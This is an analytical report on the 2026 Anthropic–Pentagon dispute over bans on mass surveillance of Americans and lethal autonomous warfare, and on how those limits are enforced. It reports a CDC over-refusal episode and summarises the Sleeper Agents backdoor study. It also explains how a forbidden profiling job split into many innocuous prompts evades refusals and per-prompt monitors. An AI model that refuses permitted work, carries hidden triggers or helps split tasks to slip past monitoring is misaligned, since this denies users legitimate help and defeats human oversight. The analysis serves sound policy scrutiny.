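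The legal gap predates the models, since the DIA was buying location data by 2018, years before it could have used Claude to study them. Amodei's argument is better understood as a claim about the labour that surveillance requires. An agency with millions of records and a few dozen analysts has to choose whom to look at, which limits surveillance even when the law allows it.

The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Carpenter* and again in *Chatrie*, noting that following a suspect for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". People could reasonably expect that the police would not do it to everyone, and the Court refused to let new technology remove that expectation. But the Court applied this reasoning to acquiring records, while Amodei applies it to analyzing them, for which neither decision requires a warrant.

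ACLU and CDT also argue that the government has at times decided in secret what surveillance is lawful. For nearly a decade the NSA collected records of virtually every telephone call made to, from or within the United States, relying on a statute that covered records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. The government had secretly decided that all the records were relevant because a few might prove useful later. After the September 2001 attacks, government lawyers also approved a warrantless wiretapping programme, and the public did not see their reasoning for years.

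People who suspect that an agency has monitored them have found it hard to get a court to rule on whether the surveillance was legal. The government argues that they cannot show it watched them in particular or, if that fails, that the case would expose state secrets. An "all lawful uses" term would therefore often permit any use the government's own lawyers consider lawful.

This is a strong reason to doubt that such a term offers much protection, but it also counts against the carve-out. Lawyers who could read "relevant" to cover every telephone call could also read "mass" so narrowly that it covered almost nothing. The carve-out does give Anthropic a right to object to their reading, if the company learns of it. ACLU and CDT filed the brief three months before *Chatrie*, so it understates the protection Americans now have when an agency demands their location records. It remains accurate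 on purchases, which the Court did not address.

One reply is that Congress, not a software company, should close any gap in the law. Some of the people who most want the gap closed also want Congress to do it. Laperruque and Ringrose think legislation would be faster than lawsuits, because *Chatrie* is still not over more than seven years after the police obtained the warrant. After the ruling, Don Bell, a lawyer at the Constitution Project, told CyberScoop that Congress needs to make it illegal to buy such data without a warrant.

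Congress had plenty of opportunity to change the law during the fight over section 702, when several reform bills were before it. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* that the Republican leadership refused to allow votes on meaningful reforms. Members of Congress may not want the change, and a supplier has no mandate to make it for them. But a contract binds only its parties, so Congress remains free to tighten or loosen the law.

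This reply does not support the Department's claim that the carve-out is needless. If Congress still has to ban a form of surveillance, that surveillance is legal now, and a contract that forbids it adds a limit that the law lacks. A defender of the Department has to drop one of the two arguments or say that "mass surveillance" means only what the law already bans.

The evidence does not show that the Department refused the carve-out because it planned to profile Americans. The Department objects to any supplier having a veto over lawful work, and it could object without having such a plan. But its efforts to remove the ban cast some doubt on the claim that the ban would change nothing.

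### What the carve-out leaves open

Because the ban covers only Americans, an agency could buy the same month of records for a city in France and have Claude profile everyone in it. That is consistent with American law, which gives foreigners abroad much weaker protection. Even the warrant that reformers want for section 702 searches would cover only Americans.

It is less clear whether the carve-out covers foreigners who live in the United States. "Americans" could mean citizens, citizens and permanent residents, or everyone in the country. In their brief, the ACLU and CDT define the word as everyone in the United States and US persons abroad, but they chose that definition only for the brief. The State Department already uses AI to search social media posts for people with "alleged terrorist sympathies", and news reports in 2025 linked this to the visas of foreign students. A student on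 a visa is not a US person in the usual legal sense. If "Americans" means only US persons in the carve-out, an agency could use Claude to monitor every foreign student in the country.

The carve-out also seems to let an analyst use Claude on purchased location records about an American suspect, even without a warrant. Anthropic's phrase doesn't limit how many people an agency may treat as suspects. Officials could list 10,000 people, monitor each one separately, and call the work targeted. The government already describes surveillance under section 702, which has some 350,000 targets, as targeted.

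The hardest word to interpret is "mass", which the court's order quotes without defining. If it covers only bulk interception, the carve-out adds little to FISA. If it also covers the analysis of purchased data about large numbers of Americans, the carve-out applies to the worked example above. "Mass" could also mean surveillance without individual suspicion, however few people are involved. The police in *Chatrie* had no suspect when they asked for data on phones near the bank, and they received data on only 19 phones. That would be mass surveillance if the test is lack of suspicion, but not if it is the number of people affected.

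It is similarly unclear how the ban applies to data that covers both Americans and foreigners. If an agency has Claude analyse worldwide location records to find foreign agents, and a tenth of the phones belong to Americans, the purpose is foreign intelligence but Claude still processes the Americans' movements. Whether the ban applies might depend on the agency's purpose, on whose data is included or on what Claude produces. Anthropic has a technical worry that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended, which suggests that the company would not consider a foreign purpose sufficient.

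Anthropic seems to have read its own ban more narrowly than its supporters might expect. The ACLU and CDT cite a New York Times report that the company did not object to the use of its models on information collected under FISA. That information may include Americans' messages collected under section 702, and the two groups write that this raises "important questions" about where Anthropic drew the line. On this reading, an agency could use Claude to search intercepted messages for an American's name without a warrant, and the ban would apply mainly to data the agency had bought.

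## What the limit on autonomous weapons forbids and allows

Anthropic's other limit bars the Department from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), no federal statute bans weapons that choose their own targets, and Congress has not legislated on how the Department uses AI models or how reliable those models must be. The law of war still applies, but the main American rule beyond it is a directive that the Department wrote and can rewrite, so an "all lawful uses" term would leave the military bound mostly by its own policy.

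### Degrees of autonomy

The usual definitions come from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They depend on what the human operator decides, not on how advanced the software is.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself towards a ship is semi-autonomous if an operator chose the ship. A weapon whose software finds, tracks and ranks possible targets is also semi-autonomous if an operator decides which to attack. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole type of tank. A drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is an autonomous weapon, because nobody has chosen which tanks it will attack.

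Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself. The directive also counts a weapon as autonomous if an operator watches it and can stop an attack, because it can still attack without approval. In the common shorthand, a person who selects the targets is "in the loop", a person who can only intervene is "on the loop", and if a weapon has neither, the human is "out of the loop".

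### Directive 3000.09

The directive requires the military to design all these weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment can consist of studying the situation and deciding to send the weapon, which may then pick its own targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. A human does not have to approve every attack, although many people read the requirement that way. The directive also does not ban any class of weapon. A 2018 US government paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

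It does require testing and approval. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must keep to the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off the attack or request instructions. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military puts them into use. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, is one of the officials who approve development.

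Some weapons need no senior review. The most important exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not people. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it also does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes abroad.

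It is hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. Either the military had proposed nothing autonomous and lethal enough to require review, or it had used waivers.

The directive may also change soon. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered Hegseth to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops, and asked how the Department would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or left operators less room for judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but the Department does not appear to have published a new version.

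### How Anthropic's limit differs

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive's definitions have spread into public debate, including the dispute with Anthropic. But Anthropic's limit does not match them. In his February statement, Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and attacking targets.

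The biggest difference is that the directive lets officials approve such a weapon, while the carve-out forbids them to use Claude in it. In other respects the carve-out is narrower, because it covers only lethal uses and only Claude, so the Department could build the same weapon with other software. The table shows how both rules apply to six cases, as far as the public wording allows.

| Use | Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic's carve-out |
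|---|---|---|
| Software suggests targets and an officer approves each one | No senior review | Allowed |
| A missile steers itself to a ship that an officer chose | No senior review | Apparently allowed |
| A laser shoots down drones over a staffed base while an operator supervises | No senior review | Apparently allowed |
| Drones find and attack soldiers, and an operator can call them off | Senior review | Unclear |
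| Drones find and attack soldiers, and nobody supervises | Senior review | Forbidden |
| Software breaks into an enemy network by itself | Not covered | Apparently allowed |

The fourth case is unclear because Amodei has described the limit in two ways. If it applies only when humans are out of the loop "entirely", an operator who can call off the drones might be enough to satisfy it. But in June 2026 he described the company's principle as "a human makes the final decision", and an operator who doesn't intervene hasn't made that decision.

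The contract phrase also refers to "warfare" rather than weapons, which matters because a large language model is more likely to run in a command centre than inside a missile. "Warfare" could cover a system in which Claude picks targets and sends orders to ordinary drones or aircraft, with no officer in between. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon as of April 2026. The ban may therefore not have hindered the military at the time, and Amodei believed it had not.

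### The reliability argument

Amodei rejects fully autonomous weapons for now, mainly because today's models are unreliable, but he called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". He also offered to work with the Department on making fully autonomous weapons more reliable, an offer he says it did not accept. In his emails to Michael, he based the limits on how Anthropic's models behave and where they fail, and said he was not second-guessing the Department's operational expertise. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that a language model can depart from its trainers' goals, and that the danger grows when it acts with little supervision.

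If tests showed that a later model chose targets at least as well as trained soldiers, Anthropic would have to lift the ban or find another reason for it. Better models would not weaken the case against mass surveillance in the same way, because a model that could profile a whole city without error would presumably worry Amodei more than current ones do.

He also begins to give another reason. In his statement, he adds that autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to show the judgment of professional troops without proper oversight, and that the necessary guardrails do not yet exist. In his January essay, he called for "bright red lines" on both autonomous weapons and surveillance to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Even perfect accuracy would not remove that concern, since a government could still turn the weapons on its own people. But the concern played a much smaller part in the negotiations,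 at least in the court's summary of them.

The Department agrees that weapons should be reliable, and its directive requires extensive testing. The two sides disagree about who decides when a weapon is reliable enough. The directive aims to achieve the mission while reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which need not be the lowest possible. A supplier, which doesn't have to win battles, might well set a stricter standard. Amodei's public statement includes no error rate or test that would satisfy him, so an outsider cannot tell how close the ban is to ending.

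### The Department's objections

Michael gave his side of the talks on the *All-In* podcast in early March 2026, after the Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. He traced part of the dispute to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence programme, which aims to put American weapons in space. SecurityWeek reported his remarks in *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

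In Michael's scenario, China has launched a hypersonic missile and the United States has 90 seconds to respond. A human operator may not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at. He considered an autonomous response low-risk because it would happen in space, against something already attacking. He also asked who could oppose a laser that autonomously shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

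The two sides disagree about how Amodei answered the missile question when Michael first asked it in December 2025. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration, who said Amodei suggested the Pentagon check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft of the company's contract language had allowed missile defence and similar uses. Michael's account partly supports Anthropic, because he recalled that the company offered an exception for the missile, though possibly only after the first conversation.

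The missile and the laser are poor tests of the carve-out. An interceptor that destroys a missile does not normally kill anyone, so it is doubtful that "lethal" warfare covers it. The Department's rules also treat supervised base defence as a lesser risk. Michael also mentioned a drone swarm, which would be a harder case if he meant American drones attacking people, but he did not make clear whether he wanted to use a swarm or stop one.

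His stronger objection was about the future. The military wants to give armed drones and underwater vehicles more autonomy because rivals such as China could do the same. Michael said he could not predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years, and he wanted a steady partner that would not lose its nerve as these weapons became real. A ban that depends on the quality of current models is poorly suited to such planning because the supplier may lift it next year or keep it for ten years, and the Department cannot control which.

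The Department's plans have since become more concrete. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Humans may still choose the targets for many of its drones, so it is hard to estimate how much of its work the carve-out would affect.

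Michael had made a more general complaint in February, reported in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He refused to let a company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Congress has passed very little on autonomous weapons. The Department must report to Congress each year on their approval and deployment, and notify it of changes to the directive and of any waiver. These laws keep Congress informed but do not set rules for when a machine may kill.

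### Targeting with a human decision

The limit on autonomous weapons allows most military work, including helping to find targets. Amodei told CBS that Anthropic accepted 98% to 99% of the military's uses, according to Fortune (2026). That figure is his own estimate, and counting uses is a crude measure because one excluded use could matter more than a hundred permitted ones.

US Central Command, which runs American operations against Iran, uses the Maven Smart System, in which Claude and other AI tools help generate "points of interest" and speed up decisions. The command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 by 6 April, according to *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026). Asked whether he was comfortable with this, Amodei said he supported a more effective military and that policy had to stay with its decision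 makers.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Planners had probably chosen many of them before the war, so the figure does not measure how long anyone spent on each. The pace still helps explain why Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, fears that human approval could become a "rubber stamp". AI can give officers more time to think, but Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed the project that produced Maven, suspects that some will use the time to make more decisions instead of better ones.

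Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 1,000 targets the software picks are wrong. Officers who catch nine out of ten errors would let one through, while officers who approve every target would let through all ten. The carve-out permits both practices because a human makes the final decision each time. But if a model is too unreliable to act alone, its suggestions are safe to use only when somebody checks them properly.

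The directive helps somewhat with this by requiring training for operators and displays they can easily understand. But it applies only to weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets may fall outside it. CSIS proposes treating software that connects detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right.

### The school strike at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American operations in Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Manson and Chang give an estimate of 120 children killed. Later reports put that number at 123 or more, and total deaths at over 150.

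In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played in the strike, because Anthropic could not see how the military used its models. He said the use would not have violated the company's policies in any case. In his view, the principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here", and the strike showed why that principle was so important.

These statements are hard to reconcile, because if Anthropic cannot see how the military used Claude, it cannot confirm that a human made the decision. Amodei is probably still right, because the weapons were reportedly Tomahawk cruise missiles, which people normally aim at a chosen place before launch.

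Much less is known about why the school became a target. An investigation began in March (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*), but the Department had not released the results by July, when members of Congress demanded them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, Bloomberg published an account that relied on officials involved in the unreleased review. Erfan (2026), writing in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarizes the causes those officials gave as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The newsletter's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only the last of these causes.

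The public evidence does not show whether Claude was among the AI tools involved, what any of them recommended, or how carefully anyone checked those recommendations. If the officials are right that people relied too much on AI, the limit would not have prevented the strike, because it requires a human to make the decision but not to check the software's suggestions.

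## How the limits are enforced inside government systems

Anthropic limits how people use Claude by training the model to refuse some requests, running software that monitors for misuse, and requiring customers to agree to a usage policy. All three limits apply to ordinary customers. On the Department's classified networks, Claude still refuses some requests, but the monitoring software cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot check whether officials follow the policy.

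Most of the public evidence on how the limits are enforced comes from the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court relied on sworn statements by two Anthropic officials, so the account comes from one side. But the Department offered no evidence against it, and its lawyers used part of it in their argument.

### Training

Anthropic has disabled a few tasks in Claude, such as helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. For most other requests it relies on a "constitution", a set of general principles that it trains the model to follow. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in evidence before the D.C. Circuit that the principles include respect for individual privacy and political freedom.

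A general principle leaves the model to judge each case. If an analyst asked for a list of everyone who had attended a trade union meeting, Claude might refuse out of respect for political freedom or treat the request as ordinary research. The two exceptions are contract terms that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing on the Department's systems, so they do not determine how Claude responds.

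Anthropic told the appeals court that Claude Gov works more readily with classified documents than the commercial model does and has different guardrails. There seems to be no public list of what Claude Gov still refuses, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would help profile a city's residents.

Training is the only one of the three limits that works without anyone from Anthropic watching, because the model itself has learned to refuse. It is also imprecise and can interfere with legitimate work.

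In the known example, from 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The court does not describe the prompts. A plausible cause is that a public health agency has to ask questions about dangerous germs that someone planning a biological attack might also ask. Anthropic says it acted promptly once it knew, but the repair took some time. In its correspondence with the Department, which began on 4 December 2025, it called the problem "now almost resolved".

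The government's lawyers referred to this episode repeatedly, presumably because if Claude can refuse a disease expert, it might also refuse an officer in the middle of an operation. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".

The CDC case is weak evidence about the military's version of Claude, which has different guardrails and is tested by the Department before use. Anthropic's head of public sector work said that, outside the contract talks, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Amodei told the Department that he knew of no case where the usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation. But the company cannot see the military's prompts, so it would know only about problems that someone reported.

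### Monitoring

On the commercial model, Anthropic runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Such systems commonly include classifiers, programs that score a prompt or an answer for signs of misuse. Another tool, the probe, looks for those signs in the model's internal activity.

Claude Gov has only limited monitoring, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block the prompt or change the answer. Anthropic cannot see the scores. It told the appeals court that once Claude is running on a partner's platform for military operations, the company cannot operate or access "any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems".

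A government inspector with the right clearance might still use the scores to find prompts worth reading. But that would be the government checking itself, and the public record does not show whether anyone in the Department reads the scores or has to act on a high one.

The arrangement described in court gave Anthropic's staff no role in reviewing the scores, and secrecy only partly explains why. A classified network cannot send its users' prompts to a company's ordinary offices, but Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance and cleared staff. In principle, some of them could review the scores inside a secure building.

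### The contract

The usage policy is the only one of the three that specifies the forbidden uses, and the district court described it as "purely contractual" on the Department's systems. Anthropic cannot read the prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model that the Department has installed.

Anthropic hands Claude to the Department or to a prime contractor as a finished model, and its part in the installation ends there. The installed model does not learn from use or change by itself, and Anthropic cannot send it a small update, as the maker of an ordinary program might. To change how Claude behaves, the company has to train a new model, and the Department has to approve it and replace the old one.

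In his March 2026 memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its limits. He also wrote of possible "backdoors", or hidden ways into the system. The Department's records contained no technical explanation of how the company could do any of this, and the Department's lawyers stopped defending the claim in the California case. The Department had also begun auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, but its lawyers did not say that the audit had found any.

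Anthropic's inability to turn Claude off during a battle helped the company in the lawsuit. But it also means Anthropic cannot turn Claude off during an illegal surveillance programme, so anyone who was counting on the carve-outs cannot rely on a shutdown to enforce them.

Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting an approval role in military decisions, because its leaders had allegedly said in December that the Department would have to call the company for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic denies this, and the court found no evidence that the company demanded anything beyond its usage policy. Even on Michael's account, the rule would have depended on an officer choosing to call, and Claude would have kept working without Anthropic's answer.

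### One forbidden request

The hypothetical agency has bought a month of location records for 91,000 phones in one American city. An official there now wants Claude Gov to name each phone's owner and write a short profile of them. In this example, the request counts as mass surveillance of Americans under the contract.

| Limit | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on the Department's systems |
|---|---|---|
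| Training | Refuses some requests | Refuses some requests, under different guardrails |
| Monitoring | Detects some misuse and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see; cannot intervene |
| Contract | Anthropic can warn the customer, or slow, suspend or end access | Anthropic cannot see the use or stop an installed model |

The Department's tests before installation would be unlikely to prevent this. They are meant to check whether Claude does the work officials want, and a model that readily profiles people would pass.

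Claude itself might refuse if the official described the whole plan in one prompt, but software would probably submit each phone's data separately. Each prompt would then contain some coordinates, public records and a question about who owned the phone, much like a proper request about a single foreign suspect. Claude couldn't tell from the prompt that 90,999 others were coming. Even if it refused one request in ten, the agency would have 81,900 profiles, and it could reword the refused requests and try again.

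The monitor would then score the prompts, and each one might look harmless by itself. The pattern would be much easier to notice, since few harmless tasks involve 91,000 nearly identical questions in a day. But someone at the Department or the company hosting the model would have to look for it. If senior officials had approved the project as lawful, an internal reviewer might see the pattern and have no reason to object.

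After that, only the contract is left to enforce the limits. Anthropic would have to hear about the project from its partner, an official, an inspector or a journalist, and much of what they knew might be classified. It could then complain to the partner, end the agreement and refuse to supply the next model. The installed model would still run until the Department removed it, and the agency would keep the profiles.

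A commercial customer who sent the same prompts would run a greater risk of being caught. Anthropic's safeguards catch only some misuse, but its software might detect the pattern, and the company could then investigate and suspend the account without anyone's permission.

### What Anthropic can change in the next model

Anthropic trains each new version of the Department's Claude, which still gives it one kind of technical power over the model. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Katsas told the lawyers to forget about a "kill switch in real time" and suggested that the Department still had reason to worry because the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Axios pointed out that this kind of opacity is common to AI models in general.

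The Department worries that Anthropic could secretly change a future model to suit its own "moral and policy judgments" before delivering it. The military would install the model in good faith and discover the change only when Claude refused an order or did the work badly.

The main protection is testing by the cloud companies and the Department, which check each new Claude model before it goes into use. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to the Department's feedback and requests.

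Such tests should catch an obvious change, like new refusals to discuss air strikes, but they are less reliable against deliberate concealment. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. A tester who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

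What the Department fears is technically possible, but the same risk applies to every supplier of a large model, and there is no evidence that Anthropic planned anything like this. The two courts gave these facts very different legal weight. The district court also noted that the Department decides when to install a new model, so it can keep the old one if it distrusts the replacement. However, the old model would soon be outdated, because models improve every few months.

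Anthropic could also announce that it would train the next Claude Gov to refuse to profile Americans in bulk. The surveillance carve-out would then no longer depend only on a promise. The Department could examine the change and decline the model.

Building the limit into the model would probably work badly. A file of phone locations does not show which owners are Americans, and Claude cannot verify that an official has a warrant. To block most forbidden requests, Anthropic would have to make Claude refuse many lawful ones, and the military would then have the CDC's problem on a larger scale. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". That fear would be more reasonable if the limit were built into the model than if it were a contract clause.

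### The Venezuela operation

On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The episode became the best public test of how much Anthropic can find out about the military's use of its model.

The court papers do not name the country or the partner. In a sworn statement of 17 March, Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation when speaking to a company that supplies the Department with operational software. News reports identified the company as Palantir. According to the news site Semafor, a Palantir executive took the remark as disapproval and told the Pentagon.

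Michael's memorandum had already listed the episode as one reason to treat Anthropic as a risk. He wrote that the company's leaders had questioned a use of their technology during active military operations, even though the contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted it. The Department feared that a supplier that disliked one mission might interfere with a later one.

Anthropic gave a much milder account. It told reporters that it had not discussed particular operations with the Department and that its conversations with partners had been routine and technical. In his February statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. Before the Department imposed any sanctions, he also told it that the company had no objection to the use of Claude in this operation. The Department does not dispute that he said so.

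The evidence does not make clear what the executive meant. The district court observed that the "questioning" might have concerned Claude's ability to do the task, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use.

The D.C. Circuit's majority described the episode as a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in the operation. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, in which he wrote that the contract clearly allowed it, and with Amodei's assurance that Anthropic did not object. Neither carve-out seems to apply, because the raid was not surveillance of Americans and nobody has suggested that Claude chose and attacked targets without a human decision.

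On either account, Anthropic did not learn about the operation from its own systems. At most, one of its executives raised the subject with a partner, whose response is not in the public record. Amodei must have relied on news reports or on what others had told him when he said the company had no objection.

Asking its partner is one of the few ways Anthropic can check on a contract, but the episode also shows that asking can hurt a supplier. The partner apparently told the customer about the conversation, and the customer used it as evidence that Anthropic was hostile. Another company in the same position might well decide not to ask.

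### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI agreed terms with the Department for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day the government moved against Anthropic. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, the company lists three technical and practical safeguards:

- **Cloud only.** The models run in data centres. OpenAI does not install them on "edge devices", meaning equipment in the field such as a drone.
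- **Its own safety software.** OpenAI runs the filters around its models and can update its classifiers. It says this will let it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits.
- **Cleared staff.** OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

OpenAI said that other developers, by contrast, had reduced their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It did not name Anthropic in that sentence, but the description fits Claude Gov fairly well. If OpenAI's system works as described, the company can detect a breach as it happens, which Anthropic cannot do.

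In an internal memorandum of 27 February, which The Information later published, Amodei called the safety layer that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was writing about a rival within hours of losing the Department's business, so his verdict calls for some caution. OpenAI's account does too, because it describes what the company expected to happen under an agreement that was one day old.

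The cloud rule is an obstacle to putting a model inside a drone, which may lose its connection. OpenAI goes further and says that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment, where the model runs on the device itself. That is true of a weapon that has to carry its model, but a model in a data centre could also pick targets and send them to ordinary drones while they are connected. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to rely on its software, its staff or the contract.

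The cloud rule does almost nothing to limit surveillance, because an agency would normally analyse millions of location records in a data centre. The classifiers matter much more, because they could count the 91,000 similar prompts in the example above and alert somebody at OpenAI. That person would still need to find out whose records they were and what authority the agency had, and officials might refuse to explain. OpenAI does not say how much its staff can see, or what they must do when a classifier raises an alarm. Whether the agency had broken any term would depend on the wording of OpenAI's contract.

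OpenAI says it could end the agreement if officials broke the terms. A company that runs its own software in the cloud can also cut off the service more easily than one that has handed over a finished model, if the Department lets it.

OpenAI's description is also hard to reconcile with the Department's case against Anthropic. In his memorandum, Michael warned against a supplier that could change or disable its technology during an operation. A supplier that updates live classifiers has more of that power than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. The Department may have trusted OpenAI more, or OpenAI may have overstated its control. Either way, a supplier's technical control seems unlikely to have been the Department's main objection.

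### Microsoft and Unit 8200

At least one large technology company has enforced a mass-surveillance ban against a military customer. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. News reports identified the unit as Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence agency.

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of enormous numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft learned of the problem from this reporting. Its standard terms forbid the use of its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company said that storing such recordings would break those terms, and hired outside lawyers to investigate.

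The company had looked into the Israeli military's use of its products earlier that year. In May it said it had found no evidence that the military had used them to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. The later investigation began with a more specific allegation about one unit and one kind of data.

Microsoft's investigators examined the company's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages between staff. They did not read the unit's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not obtain itself.

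When Microsoft learned of the breach, it could disable the services without the ministry's consent because they and the data were in its own data centres. With Claude Gov, Anthropic might also learn of a breach from a journalist with good sources, but it would have nothing to switch off. Business records might help a little, since a sudden jump in a partner's use of Claude could suggest a very large project, though not what the project was for.

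Even Microsoft acted late. The recordings had been accumulating for years before the Guardian's report, and the company cut off the services about seven weeks after it. By then, according to the newspaper, the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands, and the newspaper's sources said the unit planned to store it with Amazon.

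## The demand for "all lawful uses" and the sanctions for refusing

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two exceptions on the Department's classified networks, so the Department would probably have given up little control by leaving them in the contract. It demanded their removal anyway. When Anthropic refused, the government imposed sanctions that went well beyond ending a contract.

Most of this sequence of events comes from the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government did not contest most of these facts, but the judge ruled against it, so her choice of which to include may favour Anthropic.

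### The talks

The military was already using Claude under older terms when talks about a new platform, GenAI.mil, began in autumn 2025. Officials used the talks to reopen those terms. They told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" term.

From 4 December, Amodei and Michael argued over the terms by email. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Besides its doubts about Claude's reliability, Anthropic said that dropping limits it considered essential "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

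Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department switch to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. Many failed contract talks end with the customer buying elsewhere and the supplier keeping its terms.

The two sides still dispute what Anthropic offered on 4 December. Michael said under oath that Anthropic's leaders told the Department to call "in real time" whenever it needed an exception to a limit. Anthropic denies that it sought an approval role.

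Both accounts could be partly true. A supplier that wants to keep a general rule may offer to consider hard cases as they arise and see this as a concession. An officer would see it very differently, because some of the hardest cases leave no time to call the supplier. An exception written into the contract avoids this problem, but it covers only the cases that somebody foresaw.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand a general rule. His AI strategy for the Department, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Michael could perhaps have given Anthropic a special arrangement before then, but any real limit he conceded afterwards would have gone against the Secretary's written instruction, and other suppliers could have asked for the same. Amodei sent his detailed proposals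 six days after the order.

By then the argument was becoming public. Amodei published his essay on the dangers of AI in January and spoke to The New York Times on 12 February. Press reports quoted Hegseth as saying of the talks with Anthropic that the Department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael's and Amodei's emails both mentioned the "noise", and Amodei objected to what senior officials were saying. Michael later wrote that Anthropic had exploited the talks for public relations. On this record, both sides were making their case in the press, and Michael himself had called Anthropic's position undemocratic.

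### The ultimatum of 24 February

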